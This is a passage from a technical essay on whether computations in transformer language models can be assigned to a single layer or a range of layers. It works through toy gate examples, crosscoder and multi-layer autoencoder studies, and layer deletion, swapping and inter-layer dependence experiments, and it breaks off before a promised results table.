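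We can also split a layer into two layers. The first contains the original attention and an empty MLP, and the second contains an empty attention sublayer and the original MLP. The outputs are the same, but the original attention and MLP are now in different layers.

These rewrites move the step to a layer with a different number, so they relocate work under a literal reading of the definition. However, the same weights still perform the step on the same vector, and everything happens in the same order. The rewrites are a good objection to treating a layer's number or fractional depth as important in itself, but not to the claim that a particular trained MLP performs the step. Researchers can answer the objection by naming the MLP or by counting only the layers that write something.

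### Moving a gate to the next layer

A more serious test is whether a nonlinear step can move from one layer to the next while everything else stays where it is. Consider a small network whose stream has four coordinates and whose layers contain only an MLP. The first two coordinates hold the inputs a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, and the other two start at zero. Layer 1 contains a gate, a single ReLU unit that writes

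ReLU(a + b − 1)

to the third coordinate. This equals 1 when a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose first that there is no normaliser. After layer 1 the stream is (a, b, ab, 0). If we move the gate from layer 1 to layer 2, it still reads a and b from the first two coordinates and writes the same value. We can also split the gate into two copies, one in each layer, that each write half the value. In all three networks the stream after layer 2 is (a, b, ab, 0), so every later layer receives the same input. Both changes move computation from layer 1 to layer 2, and the architecture allows them as long as the MLP in layer 2 has a spare unit.

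We can state when this works in general. Let g be the gate's contribution, p everything else that layer 1 writes, and q everything else that layer 2 writes. The original network ends with

h + p(h) + g(h) + q(h + p(h) + g(h)),

and the network with the gate in layer 2 ends with

h + p(h) + g(h + p(h)) + q(h + p(h)).

The two agree if the gate does not depend on anything else layer 1 writes, so that g(h + p(h)) = g(h), and if nothing in layer 2 reads the gate's output, so that q does not change. If either condition fails, the outputs differ unless the errors cancel. In a full transformer, the second condition also covers layer 2's attention heads, including those that attend to this position from later tokens.

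Moving the gate to layer 2 can change the output if another unit in that layer reads the third coordinate, c. Suppose this new unit writes ReLU(a + b − 2c) to the fourth coordinate. In the original network, it writes 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. When both are 1, the gate has already set c to 1, so the unit writes 0. If we move the gate to layer 2, both units run at the same time, and c is still 0 when the new unit reads it. The unit then writes 2 instead of 0, as the third column below shows. The last column shows a separate case with RMSNorm.

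| Position of the gate | Stream after layer 1 when a = b = 1 | Value the new unit writes, no normaliser | Value of a that layer 2 reads, with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.155 |
| Half in each layer | (1, 1, ½, 0) | 1 | 1.333 |
| Layer 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.414 |

It would be too quick to conclude that the function now fixes the gate in layer 1. We can let the moved gate write −2 to the fourth coordinate as well as 1 to the third, and change the other unit to ReLU(a + b). The fourth coordinate then receives

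ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1),

which is correct for all four inputs, even though both units are in layer 2. But this network reaches the answer in another way. The original finds out whether both inputs are 1 and then uses the result, while the new network computes two quantities side by side and combines them. The pair resembles the two circuits of Geiger and colleagues. The function alone leaves the layer open here, but if we also require the second step to use the result of the first, the gate has to come earlier.

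With RMSNorm, moving the gate to another layer can change what a unit reads even if the unit doesn't use the gate's output. Suppose a unit in layer 2 reads only a. With the gate in layer 1, the stream entering layer 2 is (1, 1, 1, 0) when both inputs are 1. Its root mean square is √(3/4) = 0.866, so the unit reads a as 1/0.866 = 1.155. If the gate moves to layer 2, the stream entering that layer is (1, 1, 0, 0). The root mean square falls to √(2/4) = 0.707, and the unit reads a as 1.414.

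A smaller weight on a would correct this input but spoil another. When a is 1 and b is 0, the gate is inactive, and the unit reads a as 2 in both networks. Layer 1 could keep the length of the stream the same by writing some other vector of equal length on exactly those inputs where a and b are both 1. It would then still be computing the gate. (The gate also needs a different threshold when it works behind a normaliser, but this is easy to arrange.)

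With a normaliser, an exact move is hardly ever possible unless the rest of layer 2 is insensitive to the scale of its input. An approximate move may still be possible, because the stream of a large model has thousands of coordinates and one unit's contribution is usually a small part of it. If the relocated piece is at right angles to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long, removing it changes the overall length by only about 0.5%. How often the layers of trained models come close to meeting the conditions is an empirical question.

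Only some of the known symmetries therefore support the second view. Shared rotations, trades inside heads and MLPs, and Mazaheri's rescaling all leave each step in its layer, so they are not evidence about where a computation takes place. Merging matrices can move a step to another layer, but it requires an architecture without skip connections. The gate is the only example here of a nonlinear step changing layers in an ordinary network, and whether it can move depends on what the neighbouring units read and write. If no unit in layer 2 depends on the gate, we cannot tell from the outputs which of the two layers contains it. Otherwise, moving the gate requires redesigning the computation around it.

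### Steering vectors and the skip path

One published result appears to offer the second view more general support. A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter adds to the stream to change a model's behaviour, for instance to make its replies more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one such vector. If v is the vector and α the strength with which the experimenter adds it, then for small additions the logits change by approximately

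αJv,

where J is the derivative of the logits with respect to the stream at that layer. If some other vector w satisfies Jw = 0, then v and v + w have the same effect on the logits, to a first approximation. Such a w exists whenever the rank of J is smaller than the number of coordinates in the stream.

This argument accounts for the skip path, because J includes every route from the chosen layer to the logits. However, Venkatesh and Kurapath do not consider how much harder the skip path makes it to find a suitable w. J is a product with one factor for the unembedding, one for the final normaliser, and a factor I + D_k for each later layer, where D_k is the derivative of that layer's update. The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, which carries w forward unchanged, so the later layers remove w only if their updates cancel it exactly.

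With a final RMSNorm, moving the final stream along one direction, that of its own length, does not change the input to the unembedding. This guarantees at least one w for any given prompt. But the direction depends on the prompt, and the paper counts two steering vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs on every prompt. The first-order argument does not show that any w meets this standard in a network with skip connections.

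To estimate how many directions have no effect, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations vary across 200 prompts. They found between 57 and 63 important directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 116 and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. These figures describe how the stream varies, which is not the same as what affects the logits, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection. If they used one vector per prompt, they could not have found more than 200 directions.

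Their own test of the logits suggests that the extra vectors do have an effect. Adding a vector perpendicular to v and of the same length moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as v had in Qwen2.5-3B, depending on the trait, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama-3.1-8B. They emphasise that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further, with the smaller shift 0.47 to 0.73 times the larger.

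But a random vector in a space this large is nearly perpendicular to v, so replacing v with it changes v by √2 times as much as adding a perpendicular vector does. We should therefore expect a ratio of about 0.71 even if the logits were equally sensitive to every direction. The ratios for Qwen2.5-3B were 0.67 to 0.73. Those for Llama-3.1-8B were lower and support the paper's reading somewhat better.

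The evidence on behaviour is more favourable. Venkatesh and Kurapath used classifiers to rate the models' replies for formality, sentiment and three other traits. They tested ten random perpendicular vectors per trait, and adding one changed the ratings by an average of about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is very small. Many vectors may well have about the same effect on a trait, although they produce different outputs.

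An appendix to the paper gives a second argument, in which the weights also change. It replaces the stream h with Ah and the next layer's matrix W with WA⁻¹, so the next layer still computes σ(WA⁻¹Ah + b) = σ(Wh + b). This equation has no skip connection. In a transformer, Ah would also continue along the stream and reach every later layer. To keep the output unchanged, we would have to make the same change of coordinates throughout the stream, and RMSNorm would restrict it to a rotation. This is the shared rotation again, with v becoming Rv. Both of the paper's arguments concern which direction in a given layer has an effect, and neither is evidence that the effect could belong to a different layer.

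### What identical outputs do fix

There is one place where a network's outputs say a good deal about its internal representations. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two networks that give the same logits for every input in some set. Let γ(x) be the vector that the first network's unembedding reads for input x, and Λ the unembedding matrix. Write γ*(x) and Λ* for the second network, and suppose that both vectors have d coordinates. Then

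Λ*γ*(x) = Λγ(x) for every x.

If Λ* has rank d, it loses no information about γ*(x), so we can solve the equation to get γ*(x) = Mγ(x), with the same matrix M for every input. If Λ also has rank d and the vectors γ(x) span the whole space, M is invertible, so the two networks' final representations differ only by a linear change of coordinates. When the unembeddings include biases, the representations may also differ by a constant shift, which makes the relationship affine.

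Lee and Kondor extend the result to networks that agree only on their output probabilities. This requires the slightly stronger condition that the differences between the rows of the unembedding also span the space. They also show that when two networks agree only approximately, with an average squared distance between their logits of at most ε², a single linear map brings the two sets of final vectors to within an average squared distance of ε²/σ². Here σ is a lower bound on how much the second unembedding scales a vector in any direction, so the guarantee is weak if some directions barely affect the second network's logits.

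These vectors come after the final normaliser, so the result is compatible with Mazaheri's rescaling, which changes the length of the final stream but not the input to the unembedding. The result does not automatically extend to earlier layers. Lee and Kondor say that extending it would require finding out how the later computation constrains the earlier representations, which they leave to future work.

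The gate shows that an extension could not hold for all networks, at least without a normaliser. When nothing in layer 2 depends on the gate, the streams after layer 2, and therefore the outputs, are identical whether we put the gate in layer 1 or layer 2. But the two networks represent different things after layer 1, where one has (a, b, ab, 0) and the other has (a, b, 0, 0). No affine map turns the second into the first, because ab is not a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant.

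## The case for answering with several layers instead of one

In the small network with half of its gate in layer 1 and half in layer 2, neither half gives the full result alone, so even someone who knew every weight could not name one layer that computes it. On the third view, trained models may often be like this, and a localisation claim should then name a range of layers. As on the first view, the trained weights determine the answer, but here they probably divide many steps between layers.

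The main argument for this expectation comes from Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic. They describe the note as preliminary, and they use the argument to motivate a tool for finding features, not to settle how researchers should word localisation claims. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", usually as a direction in its activations.)

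### Neighbouring layers as almost parallel branches

Let u₁ and u₂ be the functions that give the updates of two neighbouring layers. After both layers the stream is

h + u₁(h) + u₂(h + u₁(h)).

If the second update did not depend on the first, the output of the two layers would equal h + u₁(h) + u₂(h). Both layers would read the same vector and add their results, like two halves of one wide layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore draw neighbouring layers as almost parallel branches, with one extra connection through which the earlier layer can influence the later one.

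Suppose a computation needs only one step, such as detecting that two features are both present. Some of the units that perform the step could be in one layer and the rest in the next. The two groups would run one after the other, but neither would need the other's output. Lindsey and colleagues think this might be quite natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps. The argument shows that a model can divide a step this way with little loss, but not that training produces such divisions.

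*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions of some features then have to overlap, so reading one feature picks up some interference from others. Lindsey and colleagues note that, as a consequence, most features correspond to combinations of several neurons. Their hypothesis of cross-layer superposition is that those neurons may be in different layers.

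### A network in which no single MLP computes the answer

We can build a network that divides its work in this way completely. Start with a single wide MLP whose inputs a₁, a₂, … are each 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at any time. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. One way to do this with far fewer units than pairs is to give each ReLU unit a random subset S of the inputs and let it compute

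ReLU(sum of the inputs in S − 1).

The unit stays at 0 unless at least two of its inputs are 1. To find the AND of a₁ and a₂, we average all the units whose subsets contain both. If a₁ and a₂ are 1 and everything else is 0, each of these units equals 1, so their average is 1. If only a₁ is 1, they all equal 0. If a₁ and a third input are 1 and a₂ is 0, there is some interference, because the few units whose subsets also contain the third input are above 0 when they should be 0.

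Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 10,000 units, and each unit's subset includes each input with a probability of 5%. About 25 units then include both inputs of any given pair, and a third active input raises their average output by about 0.05. The MLP approximately computes the AND of each of nearly 50 million pairs, as long as few inputs are active at once.

Next, we scatter the units at random over the MLPs of a 20-layer network, with 500 in each. We reserve one part of the residual stream for the inputs and an orthogonal part for the outputs. Every unit reads only from the first part and writes only to the second, so no MLP affects what another MLP reads. After the last layer, the stream contains exactly what the single wide MLP would have written. The 25 units for a given pair are spread over many layers, so the reading for that pair climbs from 0 to 1 in small steps. A researcher who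 counted the AND as present once the reading passed one half would usually pick a layer near the middle, although nothing special happens there.

This example leaves out the normaliser, but its effect is small if the units write small values and the final reader scales them up.

The definition of computing in superposition in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) does not fit the scattered network well. Under that definition, a layer computes in superposition when it has fewer neurons than output features, and each feature is a function of features from the previous layer. In the paper's example, layer 1 computes pairwise ANDs and layer 2 computes an OR of the results. In the scattered network, the finished set of ANDs appears only in the running total after the last layer.

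The network also supports part of the second view. Every unit meets the conditions for moving a gate, so we could put all 10,000 in one layer if its MLP were wide enough, and a single layer would then be the right answer. The outputs therefore determine neither a single layer nor a range of layers.

### What a crosscoder learns

Researchers often look for features by training a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They usually train one for each layer. In the scattered network, an autoencoder trained on the stream halfway up would find only partial results. The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues learns one dictionary for many layers at once.

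Let a_k(x) be the activation vector at layer k for an input x. The encoder computes the strengths of all the features from all L layers together:

f(x) = ReLU(E₁a₁(x) + E₂a₂(x) + … + E_L a_L(x) + b).

Each matrix E_k reads from one layer, and b is a learned offset. Feature i has a single strength f_i(x), which applies to every layer. The decoder then reconstructs each layer from these shared strengths:

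â_k(x) = D_k f(x) + c_k,

where c_k is another offset. Column i of D_k, which we can write as D_k,i, is the direction that represents feature i at layer k. The same feature can have a different direction at each layer, or a column of zeros where it is absent. Training minimises

Σ_k ‖a_k(x) − â_k(x)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) Σ_k ‖D_k,i‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over layers. The second term keeps the number of active features low, and λ sets its weight. This term multiplies each feature's strength by the lengths of its decoder columns, because otherwise the crosscoder could avoid the penalty by making f_i small and the columns long. A feature with a column of length 1 at each of four layers therefore incurs the same penalty as four equally strong features that each have such a column at only one layer. The penalty itself doesn't favor features that span several layers, but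 a limited dictionary does, because one such feature can take up one entry instead of four.

### Peaks, gradual fading and drift

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with a separate autoencoder for each layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss, although at large amounts of compute it needed about twice as much as the autoencoders to reach the same loss. The layers evidently share a good deal of structure.

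Some of this sharing occurs because a direction persists through later layers, and separate autoencoders learn it again at each one. In a hypothetical example from the note, two features are present at five successive layers and combine into a third, which is present at the last three. Separate autoencoders would find 13 features, while a crosscoder would find three. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found many features that pass through from the previous layer, and some that resemble logical combinations of earlier features. Shi and colleagues distinguish features that persist through several layers from features that several layers form together, and only the latter would be cross-layer superposition.

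Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder lengths ‖D_k,i‖ of 50 randomly chosen features to see how features are distributed over depth. Most peaked at one layer and declined on both sides, sometimes suddenly but more often gradually, and many had substantial length at most or all layers. The decoder directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even where the decoder stayed long.

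The decline after the peak may be partly an effect of scale. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately before training, and the stream's activation vectors tend to get longer with depth. A vector that stayed in the stream unchanged would therefore make up a smaller part of it at each successive layer, and its decoder length would fall. Scale doesn't explain the gradual rise before the peak, for which cross-layer superposition is one possible explanation.

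Lindsey and colleagues also suggest an alternative, in which one layer produces the feature unambiguously and the next amplifies it. Suppose layers 10 and 11 each add a vector v, so that the stream contains v after layer 10 and 2v after layer 11. Layer 11 might have computed v from the same inputs as layer 10, or it might have read layer 10's v and written a second copy. The decoder lengths are the same in both cases, but removing layer 10's contribution would leave v in the first case and nothing in the second. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling such cases apart would ideally require analyzing the circuit.

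Because the features' directions drifted across layers, they suspected that later layers do more than pass features along. But they also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output, and found many features in both places, often with quite different directions. They suggest that MLPs relay many features in a new direction without changing them nonlinearly. A layer can therefore change a feature's direction without helping to compute whether the feature is present.

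Lindsey and colleagues restricted each feature to a window of K neighbouring layers and varied K from 1 to 18. The loss improved roughly in proportion to K, with no obvious point at which wider windows stopped helping. If most features occupied about four layers, we would expect smaller gains beyond that width. So even if a range of layers is the right kind of answer, these results don't suggest a standard width for it.

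### How many layers a crosscoder feature depends on

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that decoder lengths give a misleading picture. They trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight points in the middle layers of four models, the largest of which was Gemma 2 2B. For each feature they calculated two scores of the form

coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / (largest S_k).

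The score is 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if all eight matter equally. For norm coherence, S_k is the decoder length at layer k. For functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the feature's strength when layer k's activations are replaced with zeros at the crosscoder's input. In standard crosscoders trained on Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. The paper concludes that one or two layers effectively drive each feature.

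An average near 2 does not necessarily mean two layers, since one layer with S_k = 1 and seven with S_k = 1/7 would also give a score of 2. A more important limitation is that the intervention changes only the crosscoder's input, not the language model. If we zero the crosscoder's copy of layer 12, the model has still run layer 12, and that layer's output is still present in the copies of later layers.

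Functional coherence measures how many layers the crosscoder reads from, which can differ from how many layers the model uses to compute the feature. In the scattered network, a crosscoder could read every finished AND from the stream after the last layer, and functional coherence would be 1 even though all 20 MLPs had contributed. Conversely, if one layer computed a feature that then persisted through the next seven, a crosscoder could read equally from all eight copies, and functional coherence would be 8. The result is a good reason not to treat long decoder columns as evidence of joint computation, but it is not evidence that only one or two layers compute the feature.

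A standard crosscoder has independent weights for each layer. Demou and colleagues instead build the weights from three smaller sets of numbers, one for the coordinates of the stream, one for the features and one for the layers, so that all features share the same set of patterns across layers. During training, they also hide each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5%, but still require the crosscoder to reconstruct it. A feature that depends on a single layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden.

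Average functional coherence on Pythia-410M doubled with both changes, but the shared patterns alone did not raise it. One would expect this from training that penalises dependence on one layer. Since the stream repeats much of its content, a feature can meet the new requirement by reading the same information in several places.

Nor does the additional spread explain the improvement in quality. Demou and colleagues tested whether features could identify properties such as a person's occupation or a programming language, and averaged the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over six tasks:

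| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Shared patterns only | Shared patterns and hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Hiding layers lowered the score on every model, but it may still help find more meaningful features. In the modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, and a feature for digits had 1.0. Each result comes from a single training run.

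### One feature at different depths for different tokens

A crosscoder gives each feature one strength per token, so it cannot show at which layers the feature is active for that token. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single sparse autoencoder on residual stream vectors from every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. The layers share one dictionary, but each feature has its own strength at each layer, which shows where it is active.

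For a single token, each feature was mostly active at only one layer, but that layer could differ from one token to the next. Over ten million tokens, most features were active at several layers. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the stream preserves information.

Lawson and colleagues measured how widely a feature spreads across layers by computing the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by the feature's strength there. If a feature is active only at layer 5 for one token and only at layer 15 for another, the variance is 0 for each token and 25 for the two together. Across eight models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the variance within a single token was about 1% to 10% of the same feature's variance over all tokens.

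This suggests another explanation for the gradual rise in the 18-layer model. If a feature appears at layer 5 on some inputs and at layer 9 on others, a crosscoder has to use one set of decoder columns for both cases, whose lengths may rise gradually even though the feature appears suddenly on each input. A claim that layers 5 to 9 produce the feature could then be true of the whole dataset but too broad for any one prompt.

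The autoencoder can identify a feature only while its direction stays roughly the same. Lindsey and colleagues observed that directions can drift, in which case the autoencoder may represent one lasting feature as a series of short-lived ones. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a set of learned maps that translate each layer's stream into the last layer's coordinates. With this correction, activity for a single token spread over more layers, but the overall pattern remained. The autoencoder also keeps only the 32 strongest features in each vector, so a feature may seem to disappear when others become stronger.

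Lawson and colleagues first considered joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector, which they thought might suit cross-layer superposition better. They abandoned the idea because it would not have let them follow a feature from layer to layer. Their results are therefore better evidence of where features are present than of whether several layers compute them jointly.

### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

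All of these dictionaries describe activations, which are the results of computation. Parameter decomposition instead tries to divide the weights into parts that each perform a small piece of the computation. The parts have to add up to the original weights, and only a few of them should be necessary for any one input. If the parts were allowed to span layers, the method could test the third view more directly.

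In the earliest of the three main versions, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each part is a set of values for all of the network's weights, so it can extend over any number of layers. According to Shi and colleagues, the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some with representations distributed across layers. But each part takes up as much memory as the whole network. The method's successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, saves memory by confining every part to one weight matrix. A mechanism that spans several layers then consists of several parts, which researchers have to group afterwards. In the toy networks, they already knew the correct groups.

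Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into subcomponents of the form u vᵀ, each of which reads one direction v and writes one direction u. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. Some span several attention heads, but each belongs to a single matrix and therefore to a single layer.

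Bushnaq and colleagues also provide a way to cluster subcomponents from different matrices into larger components, mainly by grouping those that matter at the same time. They rarely used it, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually. A cluster could still fall within one layer, since each layer has six matrices. The clustering also compares subcomponents only at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different tokens. The method that produces the subcomponents confines each one to a single matrix, so it would return single-layer pieces even for a model that divided most of its computations between layers.

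## How much adjacent layers of trained models depend on one another

Whether a step could easily belong to a different layer depends on how strongly neighbouring layers rely on each other. If they barely do, they behave like the almost parallel branches that Lindsey and colleagues describe, and moving a step between them has little effect on the network's output. If a layer relies on the previous layer's result, most such moves will change the output. For about a decade, researchers have studied this dependence by running the layers of trained networks in a different order.

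### Deleting and swapping layers

The first experiments used image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a network of 54 blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total as a transformer layer does. Removing any single block without retraining made no noticeable difference, except for a few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, which had a modest effect. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, removing any layer reduced performance to chance. The residual network's error rate rose from about 6% to around 20% with ten blocks removed, and removing twenty caused a severe drop in performance. Shuffling the blocks also raised the error gradually.

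Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. The signal can pass through each block or skip it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths from input to output, and removing one block leaves half of them intact. They conclude that the paths do not strongly depend on one another. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) gives a different explanation, in which one block makes a rough estimate of a representation and the next few refine it. Such a network could also survive losing a block, even though each refinement depends on the estimate so far. The paper also points out that the shuffling exchanged blocks only within the same stage, because their dimensions had to match.

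*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) either skipped each layer or swapped it with the next one. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, with 12 to 48 layers, and four open models from the Pythia family, with 24 to 32 layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The ends of the network were much more fragile. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions after that swap.

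Lad and colleagues use these and other measurements to propose four stages of inference. The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next group builds features of the text. From about halfway through the network, layers start to turn these features into candidates for the next token, and the last few sharpen the prediction, partly by suppressing candidates. If this is right, the order of the stages may matter more than the order of the layers within each one, which would fit the view that a claim about where a computation happens should name a range of layers. However, they warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can occur at once, and that averaging over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

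In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama2-7B (32 layers in total) and BERT-Large (24) in reverse order, in random order, or in parallel on the same input. Performance mostly declined gradually, and all three changes did less damage than skipping the same layers. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did far more damage, so these layers do different things even if their order is flexible.

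Performance on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, was among the fastest to decline. In one example, the parallel version of Llama2 correctly set out to multiply $16.50 by three but gave $50.50 as the answer. Sun and colleagues suggest that such problems require steps in a particular order within a single pass through the model. They also found that reordering the layers harmed Pythia-6.9B more than Llama2 and Mistral-7B.

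The parallel test is hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues averaged the layers' outputs instead of adding up their updates. With ten layers in parallel, each update was a tenth of its normal size. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times improved performance, and the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers may contribute only when they receive suitable input, but repetition would also restore the size of the total update, which could explain the improvement.

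### Whether deeper models take more steps

A model with more layers could perform longer chains of computation or divide the same computation into smaller steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

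If so, a step that takes one layer in the small model may take two in the large one, as the third view predicts. But the maps compare the contents of the residual stream at each depth, and two models could reach similar intermediate states through different updates. The result therefore supports the claim that models go through similar states in a similar order more strongly than the claim that neighbouring layers share individual steps.

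Csordás and colleagues tested dependence more directly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten GSM8K problems and measured how much the update of every later layer changed. Layers in the first half strongly influenced later ones. Layers in the second half had much less influence on later layers, although they mattered about as much for the model's predictions. The layers in the second half therefore seem to refine the next-token probabilities mostly independently of one another. They also found no sign that the model used deeper layers for harder problems or for questions with more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise reports that effective depth does not increase with task difficulty, and that it remains a roughly constant proportion of total depth as models grow.

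Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, go further and argue that most layers work like an ensemble, making similar estimates whose errors partly cancel. In Pythia models, an average middle layer turns the residual stream by an angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. They also found little correlation between the directions of successive updates, which is evidence against the idea that layers follow a smooth path. Layers could still depend on one another. For example, a layer that detects a combination of two features may write in an entirely new direction because of something the previous layer wrote.

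### The dependence between two layers

None of the swapping experiments measures dependence itself. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, define a quantity that does. Let h be the stream entering layer i, and let g_i and g_j be the functions that give the updates of layers i and j. Layer j normally adds g_j(h + g_i(h)), because it reads what layer i wrote. If layer i were missing, it would add g_j(h) instead. The difference is

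δ_ij(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h).

If δ_ij is zero, the two layers are exactly parallel branches, and running them side by side would not change the output.

Swapping the layers raises the opposite question, which is how much layer i would change if it ran after layer j. We can write this as

δ_ji(h) = g_i(h + g_j(h)) − g_i(h).

The following table compares the interventions, with g_i and g_j short for g_i(h) and g_j(h).

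| Intervention | Stream after the two layers | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | h + g_i + g_j + δ_ij | None |
| Run both in parallel and add their updates | h + g_i + g_j | −δ_ij |
| Swap them | h + g_i + g_j + δ_ji | δ_ji − δ_ij |
| Delete layer i | h + g_j | −g_i − δ_ij |

Swapping layers i and j leaves the stream unchanged exactly when δ_ij and δ_ji are equal, so a pair with δ_ij = 0 is safe to swap only if δ_ji is also zero. For example, suppose layer j's update does not depend on layer i's, so δ_ij is zero and the two layers can run in parallel. Suppose also that a gate in layer j writes to a coordinate of the stream that a unit in layer i reads. In the original order, the unit reads the coordinate before the gate writes to it. After a swap, the unit reads the gate's output, which changes the unit's update.

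A harmless swap also does not show that either quantity is zero. Suppose there is no normaliser and each layer adds a copy of the stream to the stream, so that g_i(h) = g_j(h) = h. Each layer doubles the stream, so together they turn h into 4h in either order. In parallel they would produce only 3h. The second layer adds 2h after the first has run but would add h without it, so half of its update depends on the first layer.

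*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) measures how far swapping two layers shifts a model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. For all 31 adjacent pairs in Llama-3.1-8B the value was below 0.10, and for layers 25 and 26 it was only 0.001. In Qwen3-8B, the lowest value among 102 pairs up to three layers apart was 0.056. A low value shows only that δ_ij and δ_ji are similar, or that the difference between them has little effect on the output. Garcia infers from it that δ_ij is small, so that the two updates simply add, but the doubling example shows that this does not follow. Garcia's practical advice, to use swaps when choosing which layers to remove, does not depend on this inference because it rests on separate tests of removal.

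Small swaps can also miss dependence over longer distances. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that swapping single layers, other than those near the input, barely affected a normally trained model, but swapping middle blocks of eight layers reduced its performance to chance.

Deleting layer i is no better as a test of independence, because it removes both g_i and δ_ij. If the output hardly changes, layer i may have done little for that input, or later layers may have compensated.

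### Three or more layers

A layer may also depend on several earlier ones in combination. To measure this for layers 1, 2 and 3, Kim and Lim start with the result of running all three and remove whatever smaller sets can explain. Let F^S be the stream after running only the layers in the set S, in their original order, with F^∅ = h. The three-layer part is

U₁₂₃ = F¹²³ − F¹² − F¹³ − F²³ + F¹ + F² + F³ − F^∅.

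Subtracting all three pairs removes each layer's individual contribution twice, so the single-layer terms put it back once, and the last term removes the surplus copy of the input. Most of the sum cancels, leaving only versions of layer 3's update:

U₁₂₃ = g₃(F¹²) − g₃(F¹) − g₃(F²) + g₃(h).

For any set of layers T, the same pattern gives

U_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F^S,

where S runs over all subsets of T. Kim and Lim call U_T the connected component. For two layers it equals δ_ij.

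For example, suppose layer 1 writes a = 1, layer 2 writes b = 1 without reading a, and layer 3 computes ReLU(a + b − 1). Layer 3 writes 1 if both earlier layers are present and 0 otherwise, so U₁₂₃ = 1. A study of pairs would miss this dependence, because layer 3 still writes 0 when only one of the earlier layers is present. But layers 1 and 2 are independent and could run in parallel, so the parts of a large connected component can still have some freedom in where they belong.

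To compare models, Kim and Lim divide the length of U_T by the length of the actual update of the last layer in the set. They warn that this ratio is not the fraction of the update that depends on the other layers. The ratio can exceed 1. If a layer adds v when its predecessor is present and −v when it is absent, then δ is 2v and the ratio is 2.

### What happens during training

Kim and Lim measured the ratio for adjacent layers in seven models whose developers released checkpoints from training. The following table gives the results for pairs, and its last two columns show the factor by which a deletion, described below, multiplied the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error).

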